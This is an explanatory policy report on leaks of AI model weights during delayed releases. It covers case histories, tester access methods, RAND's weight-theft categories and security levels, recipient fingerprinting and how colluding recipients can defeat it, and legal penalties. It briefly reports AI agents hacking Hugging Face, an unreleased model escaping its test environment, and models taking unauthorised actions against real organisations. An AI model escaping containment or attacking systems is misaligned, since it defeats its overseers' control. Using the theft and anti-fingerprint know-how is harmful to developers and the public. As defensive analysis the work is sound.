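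Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. The start-up Stability AI released it in stages in August 2022, together with the software company Runway and researchers at LMU Munich. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. Researchers could now apply for the weights and, if approved, download them from Hugging Face. The company promised a public release "soon".

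Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before their public release on 22 August, the day Willison (2022) linked to the announcement in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) dates the leak to 12 days after Stability began offering hosted access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* lists a reported leak on 4chan under the date 17 August and adds that users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities. If that date refers to the leak rather than the fakes, the weights came out five days early.

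The leaker's name is not public. The 10,000 testers are unlikely suspects because they used a hosted version and didn't need the files. That leaves the approved researchers and people at the organisations that built or stored the model. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, considered gated downloads unreliable because researchers share things within the same circles, and a developer can't fully monitor whether they pass on their passwords or the weights. But Solaiman still thought gating had some use as an obstacle to sharing.

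The leak shortened Stability's delay by only a few days, which would probably have made little difference. Once the weights were public, users easily bypassed the filter against sexual images. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that pornography made with modified versions then spread across the internet, some of it resembling real people. Preventing this would have required changing the model itself, and probably a much longer delay. Solaiman wrote that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

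### A partner that published first

The next dispute over Stable Diffusion came in October 2022, when Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability called it a leak of its intellectual property and asked the site to remove it. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, announced the request in a public discussion titled *Legal issue(s)* and asked both companies to explain themselves there. Hugging Face did not know what agreements the two companies had with each other.

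Runway's chief executive replied that Patrick Esser at Runway and Robin Rombach at LMU Munich had created the model, and that there had been no breach. The chief executive also thanked Stability for its "compute donation", which presented Stability as a sponsor rather than the model's owner. Stability then withdrew its request, and Hugging Face closed the matter.

This was a leak if Stability was the developer, but if Runway was, the company published its own model and the delay had never bound it. Some users in the discussion believed that Stability had held version 1.5 back to limit sexual images and deepfakes. If so, Stability had safety concerns but could not make Runway wait.

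One user also argued that Stability could not legally stop publication. Version 1.5 continued the training of earlier versions, and their licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute modified models. Such a licence doesn't oblige a company to hand over an unpublished model, but Runway already had version 1.5. A law that delays release would therefore have to bind every organisation that helped to train a model, or at least everyone who kept a copy, because any of them with a copy could otherwise release it early.

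### The break-in at NovelAI

NovelAI is a subscription service from the US company Anlatan that generates stories and images. It added image generation on 3 October 2022, using its own modified version of Stable Diffusion. Three days later it suffered a data breach. Its source code leaked, and copies of the image model spread as well.

The leaked files were still spreading eight weeks later. GitHub (2022) published a takedown notice dated 30 November in which Anlatan complained that a user was distributing its "model and development code". Anlatan had caught this user once before. The user's page linked to the leaked files and included part of the company's internal software. Anlatan also listed 23 "forks", copies of the page that other users had made under their own accounts. The page's title advertised a version for computers with little graphics memory, so people were adapting the leaked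 software as well as storing it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), takedowns like this are a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but not to determined ones. Anlatan had to find and report each fork separately, but a GitHub user can make a new one with a few clicks.

The leak did not cut short a planned delay, because Anlatan was selling access to a hosted model and was not preparing to publish one. It does show that an intruder can take a model's weights even when customers have only hosted access. NovelAI is the clearest public example of a leak through intrusion, although the research organisation RAND has described many ways an intruder could reach a developer's weights.

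### Llama 3.1, a day early

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, according to the licence on Hugging Face. That day, GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, had allegedly appeared on Hugging Face the day before and that 4chan users were offering it for download.

The newsletter gave the size of the files as almost 820 gigabytes, while NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gave it as 763.84. The two figures probably describe the same files. Some software counts a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes instead of a billion, and 763.84 of those larger units come to about 820 billion bytes. The size also fits the model, since 405 billion parameters at 2 bytes each take up 810 gigabytes. The files could still have been fake, but a hoaxer would have had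 to produce that much data.

Nobody has publicly identified the source. NewBeeNLP wrote that a Hugging Face page had appeared and then vanished, apparently because its owner had not made it private in time. That would suggest a mistake by someone preparing for the launch, perhaps at Meta or a partner company, but neither newsletter traced the owner.

The leak could not be undone, but it hardly mattered because few people could have run the model before Meta released it for free. People had time to download the files before the launch, which would have taken about 1 hour and 50 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. However, holding the model in memory at full precision takes at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, and most people could not have arranged that in time.

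### Mistakes by the developer

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, an open-weight language model, and deleted it a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that the company required before release, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, which took this detail from The Information. Toxicity tests check how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text.

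Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2 within a few hours of releasing it, but several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Enthusiasts watch for new models and download them at once, and a sudden deletion probably also encourages them to share their copies. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

Microsoft required models to pass a test before release, and its own staff overlooked the rule. No intruder was involved and no outsider broke a promise. Better security against theft would not have helped, but an upload system that blocked any model without a test result might have.

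OpenAI may have made a smaller mistake with gpt-oss-120b. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* reports that the company postponed the model several times for more safety testing. OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025, the date on its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A few days earlier, in *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, Hacker News user skadamat had shared an X post about an early upload. Commenters argued over whether OpenAI had been careless or had done it "accidentally on purpose". It is unclear whether anyone copied the weights. If nobody did, the delay held, and the early upload revealed only the model's existence and size.

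### Leaks and breaches in 2025 and 2026

There is no well-documented leak of a leading developer's weights from 2025 or 2026. In the nearest case, Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code shows how the tool works, but the tool still needs a hosted model to produce its answers. Weights are also less likely to be included in a software package unnoticed, because they are thousands of times larger than the code.

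In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned a separate case in which an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. No weights are known to have left OpenAI in either incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes findings on how the agents carried out the Hugging Face attack.

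### The access breach of Claude Mythos Preview

The most serious known failure of restricted access in 2026 did not involve weights either. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic withheld it from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

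A small group of outsiders was using the model the same day. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord to gather information about unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which drew on a Bloomberg report of 21 April. The group guessed Mythos's web address from the way Anthropic named those of its other models. An employee of an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, added that the guess relied on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training.

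The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks, reportedly out of curiosity and not for attacks. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for public agencies, reports that there were three intruders, and that by 28 April Anthropic had revoked the access and had found no other problems of this kind.

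Anthropic could end the breach because the group had access to the model but no copy of its weights. If a partner's contractor had copied the weights, closing every account would not have stopped the copy from working.

Revoking access could not take back answers the group had already saved, and a single answer from Mythos might be a working attack on a web browser. The host also has to notice intruders before it can revoke their access. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, so it may have learned of the group from Bloomberg. Two weeks of undetected use is nearly half of the 30 days that the US government's voluntary review allows.

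David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also believed that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily a Discord group had done so. His argument about the number of people with access is stronger, and it would apply even more strongly to copies of the weights. With 2,000 holders, each posing the same hypothetical one-in-a-thousand risk used for LLaMA, the chance that nobody leaks is about 14 per cent.

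The delay still gave Mozilla time to fix flaws in its Firefox browser before the public had the model. By 21 April, Mozilla had used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 of them. Three curious strangers also had the model during that time.

### Two delays that held

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, because it worried about misuse of the larger versions. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and apply lessons from each model to the next. Meanwhile, it monitored how people used the published versions, worked with outside partners and studied ways to detect machine-written text. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington also released their text generator, GROVER, in stages.

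No leak of the larger versions of GPT-2 is known, though they were easy to copy. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, which at 2 bytes each come to 3 gigabytes, or 24 seconds on a connection of 1 gigabit per second. LLaMA's smallest version was more than four times as large and leaked in about a week. The most obvious difference between the two cases is that Meta invited researchers all over the world to apply for copies, which OpenAI had not done for the unreleased versions of GPT-2.

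Other researchers trained and published their own version of the largest GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Replication does not require anyone with access to the original weights to break a rule, and the first developer's security measures cannot prevent it. But it does take money and skill, so a delay is more useful when few others could build the same model.

It is also hard to say what the nine-month delay achieved. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* mentions that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the staged release. The caution may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The smaller versions were public throughout, so the lack of misuse fits the second explanation at least as well.

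The other delay was much shorter, lasting 11 days in July 2026, from Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 to its publication of the weights. According to ComplexDiscovery, independent evaluators placed the model near Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, and it led one of the rankings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers.

Demand for the files must have been high, since shares in American AI companies fell after the launch, but no early copy of K3 is known to have appeared. The number of people who could access the weights is not public. The size of the files may have helped a little, though copying them would have taken only three and a half hours of the 11-day delay. It is also not known whether Moonshot used the delay for safety work. By Solaiman's estimate, 11 days is too short for serious research into a model's social effects, although it might be enough to fix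 an urgent fault.

### The cases side by side

| Case | How it came out | Dates | Who had the weights or access | What escaped | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Delay held; others replicated the model | Nine months in 2019 | OpenAI; full list not public | No known leak | Does not apply |
| Stable Diffusion | Leak during a research preview | About 17 August 2022; official release 22 August | The developers, Hugging Face and approved researchers | Weights | No |
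| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A partner published it | October 2022 | At least Runway and Stability AI | Weights | No; Stability dropped its objection |
| NovelAI | Break-in | 6 October 2022 | Anlatan, then the intruder | Image model and source code | No |
| WizardLM 2 | Developer's mistake | April 2024 | Microsoft researchers | Weights | No; others had copies within hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Source unknown | 22 July 2024; official release 23 July | Not public | Reportedly the full weights | No |
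| gpt-oss-120b | Reported early upload | Start of August 2025; official release 5 August | OpenAI; others not public | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access breach through a contractor | From 7 April 2026; revoked by 28 April | About 50 organisations with access | Use of the model | Yes, except for saved answers |
| Kimi K3 | Delay held | 16 to 27 July 2026 | Not public | No known leak | Does not apply |

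### Why the table gives no leak rate

The table can't be used to estimate how often delays fail, because its cases are not a fair sample of all delays. This count excludes NovelAI and Mythos, whose developers were not about to publish the weights, and gpt-oss-120b, where the facts are unclear. Of the six remaining models, four came out early.

Thousands of people download a leaked model and journalists write about it, but a delay that works usually produces no news. Almost every open-weight model spends some time on its developer's machines between the end of training and publication, often while staff and outside testers use it, and nobody reports that the weights stayed there. GPT-2 and K3 are in the table because they were famous for other reasons. Nobody has counted the other delayed releases that passed without incident. The failure rate would be 4 in 100 if there were 94 of them, and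 4 in 1,000 if there were 994.

Some failures are also missing from the record. A spy who copies a model has good reason to keep quiet, and a developer that discovers the theft may do the same. Leaks of obscure models may go unnoticed because few people want the files. These missing failures make delays look safer than they are, and the missing successes have the opposite effect. There are probably far more missing successes than missing failures, but that is a guess, and it doesn't cover theft by governments.

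Even a complete list would have to show more than whether each delay held. It would also need to show how many people could copy the weights, and for how long. Suppose that 50 people can copy the weights of each of two models, and that one developer waits 11 days before release and the other 270. The first model is exposed for 550 "holder-days" and the second for 13,500, about 25 times as many. If neither leaks, the second result is much better evidence of good security, but each model would fill one row in a table like this one.

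Models also differ in how much they are worth stealing. A hobbyist might leak an image model for fun, but a model that can break into banks would attract professional thieves and should be better guarded. A rate measured on 2022 models would therefore be a poor forecast for 2026 models. Estimating a useful rate would require someone to register delays when they begin, record how many people can copy each model and for how long, and report every outcome, including delays that held. Developers have most of this information but do not publish it.

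## Can outsiders test a model without being able to leak it?

Outside testing is one of the main reasons to delay a release, but it can also make a leak more likely. Suppose that 50 of a developer's employees can copy the weights, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the hypothetical figure used in earlier examples. The chance that nobody leaks them is about 95 per cent. If the developer then sends copies to ten testing organisations, and 15 people at each have access, the total rises to 200 people and the chance of no leak falls to about 82 per cent.

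Outsiders can run most tests without a copy of the weights, so most testing need not add to the number of parties that hold them. But some tests need much closer access to the model than an ordinary user has.

### Five ways to give testers access

| Access | What a tester can examine | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The model's answers, and sometimes the probabilities behind them | Saved answers; perhaps some information about the weights |
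| Hosted fine-tuning | Also how the model behaves after further training | The same, including answers from the modified model |
| Work on the developer's own machines | Potentially everything, including the model's internal calculations | What testers remember or note down; the weights, if the machines allow copying |
| Secure hardware running encrypted weights | Whatever the approved software allows | Answers; the weights, if the hardware or software has a flaw |
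| A full copy | Everything | The weights |

Hosted access gives the developer the most control. The developer can check testers' identities, limit how many questions they send and block them at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). Some hosts also show the probability of each possible next word, which tells a tester more than the answer alone. A model with a 51 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous request is much less safe than one with a 99.9 per cent chance, but a tester who asks only once may get a refusal from both.

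Testers who use a hosted model may not know what they are testing. The host can put filters between the user and the model, or replace the model with a newer version without telling anyone. This is a serious problem if the developer plans to publish the weights, because people who download them can leave the filters off. The developer should let testers work without filters and tell them which version they are testing.

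Testing without filters also carries risks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute turned off important cyber-safety filters while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The institute had also given the models internet access, and they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

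Hosted access may also reveal something about the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) noted that researchers had used ordinary access to several OpenAI models to work out one component of each, the table that links words to the numbers the model calculates with. This table is a small part of a large model. Some experts RAND interviewed thought extracting a whole model this way would be very easy, while others thought it obviously impossible.

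With hosted fine-tuning, testers send training examples to the developer, who trains a modified version of the model, lets the testers query it, and keeps the modified weights. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for open-weight models because users will modify these models after release. They mention several studies that exposed weaknesses through hosted fine-tuning. But the developer decides which methods testers may use and for how long, and a test that stops after 500 training steps cannot establish what would happen after 5,000.

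Some tests require a look inside the model while it runs, for example to find out whether it detects that it is being tested. Testers can run these on the developer's machines, either in its offices or through a locked-down connection. The senators asked Meta about a similar arrangement after the LLaMA leak. Under RAND's strictest rules, even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room.

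Testers could still learn trade secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that even a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. A developer may therefore want testers to sign strict confidentiality agreements, which could limit what testers tell the public.

Secure hardware could let testers run a model on their own premises without being able to read its weights. In this approach, called confidential computing, the weights arrive encrypted, and a protected part of the chip decrypts them only after a check confirms that the machine is running approved software. This could suit a government agency with classified test questions, because it would not have to send them to the developer.

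RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a promising next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for everyday use. Its protection also depends on the chip. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw in some graphics chips that let one program read data left in memory by another, possibly including model weights.

A full copy gives testers the most freedom, because they can change the model however they like, keep the same version for as long as they need and work without the developer watching. However, many testers could not afford to run a large model. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips, even at reduced precision. A university group without that budget would learn more from good hosted access than from a copy of the weights.

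A full copy is also only as safe as the tester's computers. RAND warns that thieves can steal a well-guarded model's weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. For example, a developer might spend millions protecting its data centre but send the weights to a laboratory with one part-time system administrator.

### RAND's study of weight theft

RAND based its 2024 study on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used against other kinds of computer system, and sorted them into nine categories:

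- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as working out weights from a model's answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical access, from a false visitor to an armed raid
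- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing an agent on the staff

A strong defence against one category does little against the others. Good software security will not stop an employee who takes a bribe.

RAND then set out five security levels. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
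|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by more than one person, software that makes copying harder |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
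| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

Level 5 also forbids moving the weights off the isolated network except for actual use of the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a developer at level 2. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both appear to have involved people with legitimate access, or people who got it from them. A developer could take every level 2 measure and still be open to the same kind of leak.

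Insiders may leak a model without thinking of themselves as traitors. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who they work for and tell an employee a story that fits the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might leak a model on principle, without being paid. Background checks that look for debts or foreign contacts could easily miss such a person.

### Fewer people, two approvals and slower connections

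The simplest protection against insiders is to let fewer people reach the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a model could not be secure unless very few people had access, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought such a strict limit unnecessary or impractical. Letting staff use a model without being able to read its files would resolve part of this disagreement. Most work with a model involves sending it inputs and studying the results, and RAND recommends software that allows this but makes the weights difficult to copy.

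RAND's level 3 also includes approval by more than one person for sensitive actions. If 100 people can reach the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to leak them, the chance that at least one is willing is about 9.5 per cent. If copying the files takes two people, a leak needs at least two willing people among the 100, and the chance of that is under 0.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently and that the second person checks the request, since an approver who clicks "yes" on everything provides no protection.

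A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 0.1 megabits per second, even a heavily quantised, 32.5-gigabyte copy of the largest LLaMA model would take 30 days to transfer. The same connection could carry about 2,000 words of answers per second, plenty for a small group of testers.

The limit would be far too low for a service with millions of users. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about the measure. Some found it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. During a delay, when only staff and testers use the model, the limit should be much less disruptive than after a commercial launch. It has to apply to every route out of the building, including removable disks.

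### What developers had in place by 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including an early version of a limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people approve access to the weights. It designed the controls mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders who already had lasting access to systems that handle the weights, though these insiders are among the people best placed to leak the weights.

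In its July 2026 study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, RAND wrote that the measures at its lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most leading developers "might already be implementing". This is a cautious guess about only the easier measures, so it isn't evidence that a typical developer could stop a determined insider or a foreign intelligence service.

A developer's own controls also don't cover its contractors. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a security test. According to Nolan, the outside testing firm Irregular had set up the test incorrectly, which gave the model internet access it was not meant to have. There is no sign that weights escaped, but in any testing programme an unplanned internet connection could also let files out.

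### Custody during a government review

Executive Order 14409 lets developers attach conditions when they give the US government early access to a model. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not define those requirements. It sets no maximum number of reviewers, does not require two people to approve a copy and creates no duty to tell the developer about a loss. It also states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce against the United States, so a developer whose weights leaked from a government office could not sue under the order alone.

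The unpublished framework of August 2026 seems more specific. Nolan reported that the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail. The logs would help investigators find a leaker and might deter one, but they would not stop someone with legitimate access.

Nolan also quoted an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and took "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If that is right, the rule could reduce the number of holders at the developer while the government adds some. But "employees" could also refer to government employees.

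Two other reported details increase the risk. Officials from several parts of the administration would run the review, which could give more people access than if one agency ran it. The government also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, so a leak would release something close to the finished product, unlike the old model that Mistral lost.

After the review, the developer may give early access to "trusted partners", and WilmerHale expected companies to negotiate who these would be. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might get access to covered models where appropriate. Few of them could protect the weights from criminal groups and foreign governments that wanted them, but they could use a hosted model to look for flaws in their own systems without holding the weights.

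The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If so, none of these protections would apply to a delayed open-weight release, and the developer and its testers would have to agree on their own rules.

### How a fingerprint identifies a recipient

If a developer does hand out copies, it can mark each one differently. Suppose there are ten places in the model where the developer can make one of two small, harmless changes, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Ten places allow 2^10, or 1,024, different patterns, so each of 1,024 recipients can get a unique one. Recipient 613 might get 1001100101, which is 613 in binary.

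When a copy appears online, the developer downloads it, reads the ten marks and looks up the pattern in its records. The developer does not need a search warrant or the leaker's help, because the evidence is in the public copy.

In practice, ten marks would be too few. If later training changed the last mark from 1 to 0, the pattern would wrongly point to recipient 612. A model with no marks would also seem to match somebody, since every possible pattern belongs to a recipient. With 30 marks there are more than a billion patterns, and the chance that a random one matches any of the 1,024 recipients is about one in a million. The developer can also choose patterns that differ in many places, so that the right recipient is still the closest match if a few marks are damaged.

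One kind of mark is a secret question with an unusual answer. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained models to continue certain ordinary-looking sentences in a particular way. Each sentence is a yes/no mark, because a copy has either learned the continuation or not.

A random word as the continuation is easy to recognise as a mark, but teaching a model many random continuations makes it worse at other tasks. Very likely words do no harm, but unmarked models would produce them too. The researchers therefore ranked the possible next words by probability, skipped the most likely ones, which together made up 80 per cent of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. Before training, the model chose these words about 1.4 per cent of the time on average. The method put 24,576 marks into an 8-billion-parameter version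 of Llama 3.1 without a significant loss of quality. An earlier method that also used natural sentences did noticeable damage after 256 marks.

Training a separate model for every recipient would be slow and expensive. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) avoids this for models that consist of many smaller networks, called experts. A component called the router sends each piece of text to a few of the experts. Liu, Shin and Wang prepared small changes to the weights that make the router choose a particular expert when the text contains a secret phrase.

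By default, their code has 16 positions with four possible values each, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The developer trains 64 small changes once, one for each value at each position, and then adds the right 16 to each recipient's copy. In tests on 50 marked copies of each of five models, the researchers recovered every position of the code when they had the weights. When they could only query the model, they identified the recipient with at least 98.8 per cent accuracy. A public leak is the easier case because the developer can examine the file directly.

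### Do fingerprints survive changes to the model?

People usually modify a leaked model, and the leaker may do so before uploading it. Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 marks into a model and fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions. About 77 per cent of the marks survived. When they started with 8,192 marks, more than 60 per cent survived, which left about 5,000. Fine-tuning on more examples removed more marks.

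The developer can make the marks more durable by weakening the protection for the model's general abilities. With weaker protection, 97 per cent of the 1,024 marks survived, but the average score on a set of standard tests fell from 61.1 to 58.0. Testers looking for dangerous abilities might worry about this drop, because a marked copy that performs worse could make the model look safer than it is.

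Merging does more damage. The researchers mixed a marked model with an unmarked relative and counted the marks that remained:

| Share of the marked model in the mixture | Marks that survived |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 4.5 per cent |

Even 4.5 per cent of 1,024 marks is about 46, which might be enough to identify a recipient. A leaker who keeps only a tenth of the stolen model also loses most of what made it worth stealing. Merging requires a closely related model without marks, and before a new model's release there may be none outside the developer, unless the new model was built on public weights, as miqu was on Llama 2.

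Quantisation rounds the weights, so it can erase marks that depend on very small differences. If a mark changes one weight from 0.512 to 0.514 and quantisation rounds both to 0.5, the mark is gone. A learned answer depends on many weights at once and should be harder to erase, but Nasery and colleagues did not report a test of this. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mark for multiple recipients that withstood quantisation, fine-tuning and the removal of some weights. Liu and colleagues accept that quantisation might change the router's choices, and provide a second way to read the code directly from the weights. Quantisation is an important test for any scheme because the watermarked Mistral model leaked in quantised form.

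Researchers also disagree about how reliable the existing methods are. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares its method with two others, including that of Nasery and colleagues, and reports that its own is more robust and harder to notice. It applies a strict standard, under which a fingerprint is unreliable in a given setting if even one of five detection attempts fails. That standard makes sense for a company checking a rival's hosted service, but a developer checking a publicly leaked model can repeat the test as often as it likes.

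### Recipients who compare copies

Two dishonest recipients can find some of the marks, which one alone cannot do, by comparing their files and seeing where the copies differ. Suppose that recipient 613 has the pattern 1001100101 and recipient 357 has 0101100101. Only the first two marks differ. If the recipients make a combined copy with both of these marks set to 0, the pattern becomes 0001100101, which the developer's records assign to recipient 101, who was not involved.

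They may not need to find the marks. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that recipients of an image model could average their copies to get a model whose fingerprint did not reliably match any recipient's. This required no retraining and did not reduce image quality. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several data owners train together, found that averaging two copies damaged the marks more than any other change it compared, and the averaged model still did its task well.

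The usual defence is to give different recipients many of the same marks. In their main test, Nasery and colleagues gave each copy each of 2,048 marks with a probability of 24.3 per cent, so each copy got about 500. Any three copies then share about 29 marks (2,048 × 0.243^3), which the recipients can't find by comparing their copies because all three respond to them in the same way. An innocent recipient's copy would have only about seven of the 29. The developer checks which marks a leaked model responds to and picks the recipient whose copy had the most of them.

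In simulations with 2,048 recipients, this method almost always identified one of three colluders once there were more than about 2,048 marks, but it is not guaranteed to find all three. Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of marks the researchers could prove sufficient grows with 2^K × K^(K+1), where K is the number of colluders, which is 32 for two colluders, 648 for three and 16,384 for four.

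Nasery and colleagues expect large groups of colluders to be rare because running several copies of a model side by side multiplies the cost. This is a reasonable argument for companies that secretly offer a stolen model as a service. It is weaker for a leak, since people can average their copies into one file that costs no more to run than a single copy. Liu and colleagues address averaging with a type of random code designed for tracing colluders, but their method also works only up to a chosen group size.

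Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. If 40 people at a testing company could reach its copy, the developer needs the company's access records to narrow the search. If an intruder stole the files, the fingerprint will identify the company they were stolen from.

Tracing cannot bring leaked weights back, so it protects a delay only by discouraging people from leaking. It will not discourage an intruder who has no link to the recipient, or an employee who exposes the files by accident. Suppose, generously, that fingerprints halve every holder's chance of leaking a model, from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. With 1,000 holders, the chance that nobody leaks rises from about 37 to 61 per cent. Moving 900 of those people to hosted access, without any fingerprints, would raise that chance from about 37 to 90 per cent.

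## What penalties could a person who leaks weights face?

There is no public record of a criminal charge or a lawsuit against anyone for leaking a model's weights. The people behind the LLaMA, Stable Diffusion, NovelAI and Mistral leaks remain unnamed. The most similar court cases involve two engineers accused of copying other secrets from AI companies. Neither engineer published anything, so the cases are only a rough guide to how judges would treat a leaker.

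A leaker in the United States could face these claims and charges:

| Ground | What the other side must prove | Most that a first offender faces |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A valid agreement, a broken promise and resulting harm | Compensation and a court order |
| Trade-secret theft (civil) | The information was valuable because it was secret, the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and someone took or disclosed it improperly | Compensation, up to tripled for wilful and malicious theft, and a court order |
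| Trade-secret theft (criminal) | The same kind of secret, knowingly taken or disclosed; intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically; intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine per count |
| Economic espionage | Knowing theft of a trade secret, with intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government | 15 years and $5 million per count |
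| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entry without permission to a computer, or part of one, to obtain information | 5 years and $250,000 if the information is worth more than $5,000 |

### Breach of contract

An AI company's staff usually promise to keep its secrets. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, attached its standard agreement to its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, Xuechen Li. The agreement forbids employees to disclose or publish confidential information during and after their employment, and requires them to return or delete every copy when they leave.

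A researcher with gated access normally accepts a licence, so the developer can sue the researcher directly for breach of contract. A customer's employee may have an agreement only with the customer. The developer would then have to sue the customer, which could dismiss the employee or make its own claim against them. The developer can't sue an intruder for breach of contract, because the intruder never agreed to one.

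Breaking a contract is not a crime. In a lawsuit over the breach, the amount of the loss is usually the hardest thing to prove. xAI told the court that the full harm from Li's conduct "may be impossible to assess". Even if a court could calculate the loss, few individuals could pay for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A contract can set the damages in advance, but US courts generally enforce such a clause only if the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss.

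### Are weights still secret after hundreds of people have them?

xAI names model weights first in its list of trade secrets, and weights fit the legal definition well if the developer guards them. Sharing a secret doesn't end its protection as long as the people who receive it have a duty to keep it. Weights held by 500 researchers who all signed confidentiality agreements could still be a trade secret. If five researchers received them with no such duty, they probably would not be.

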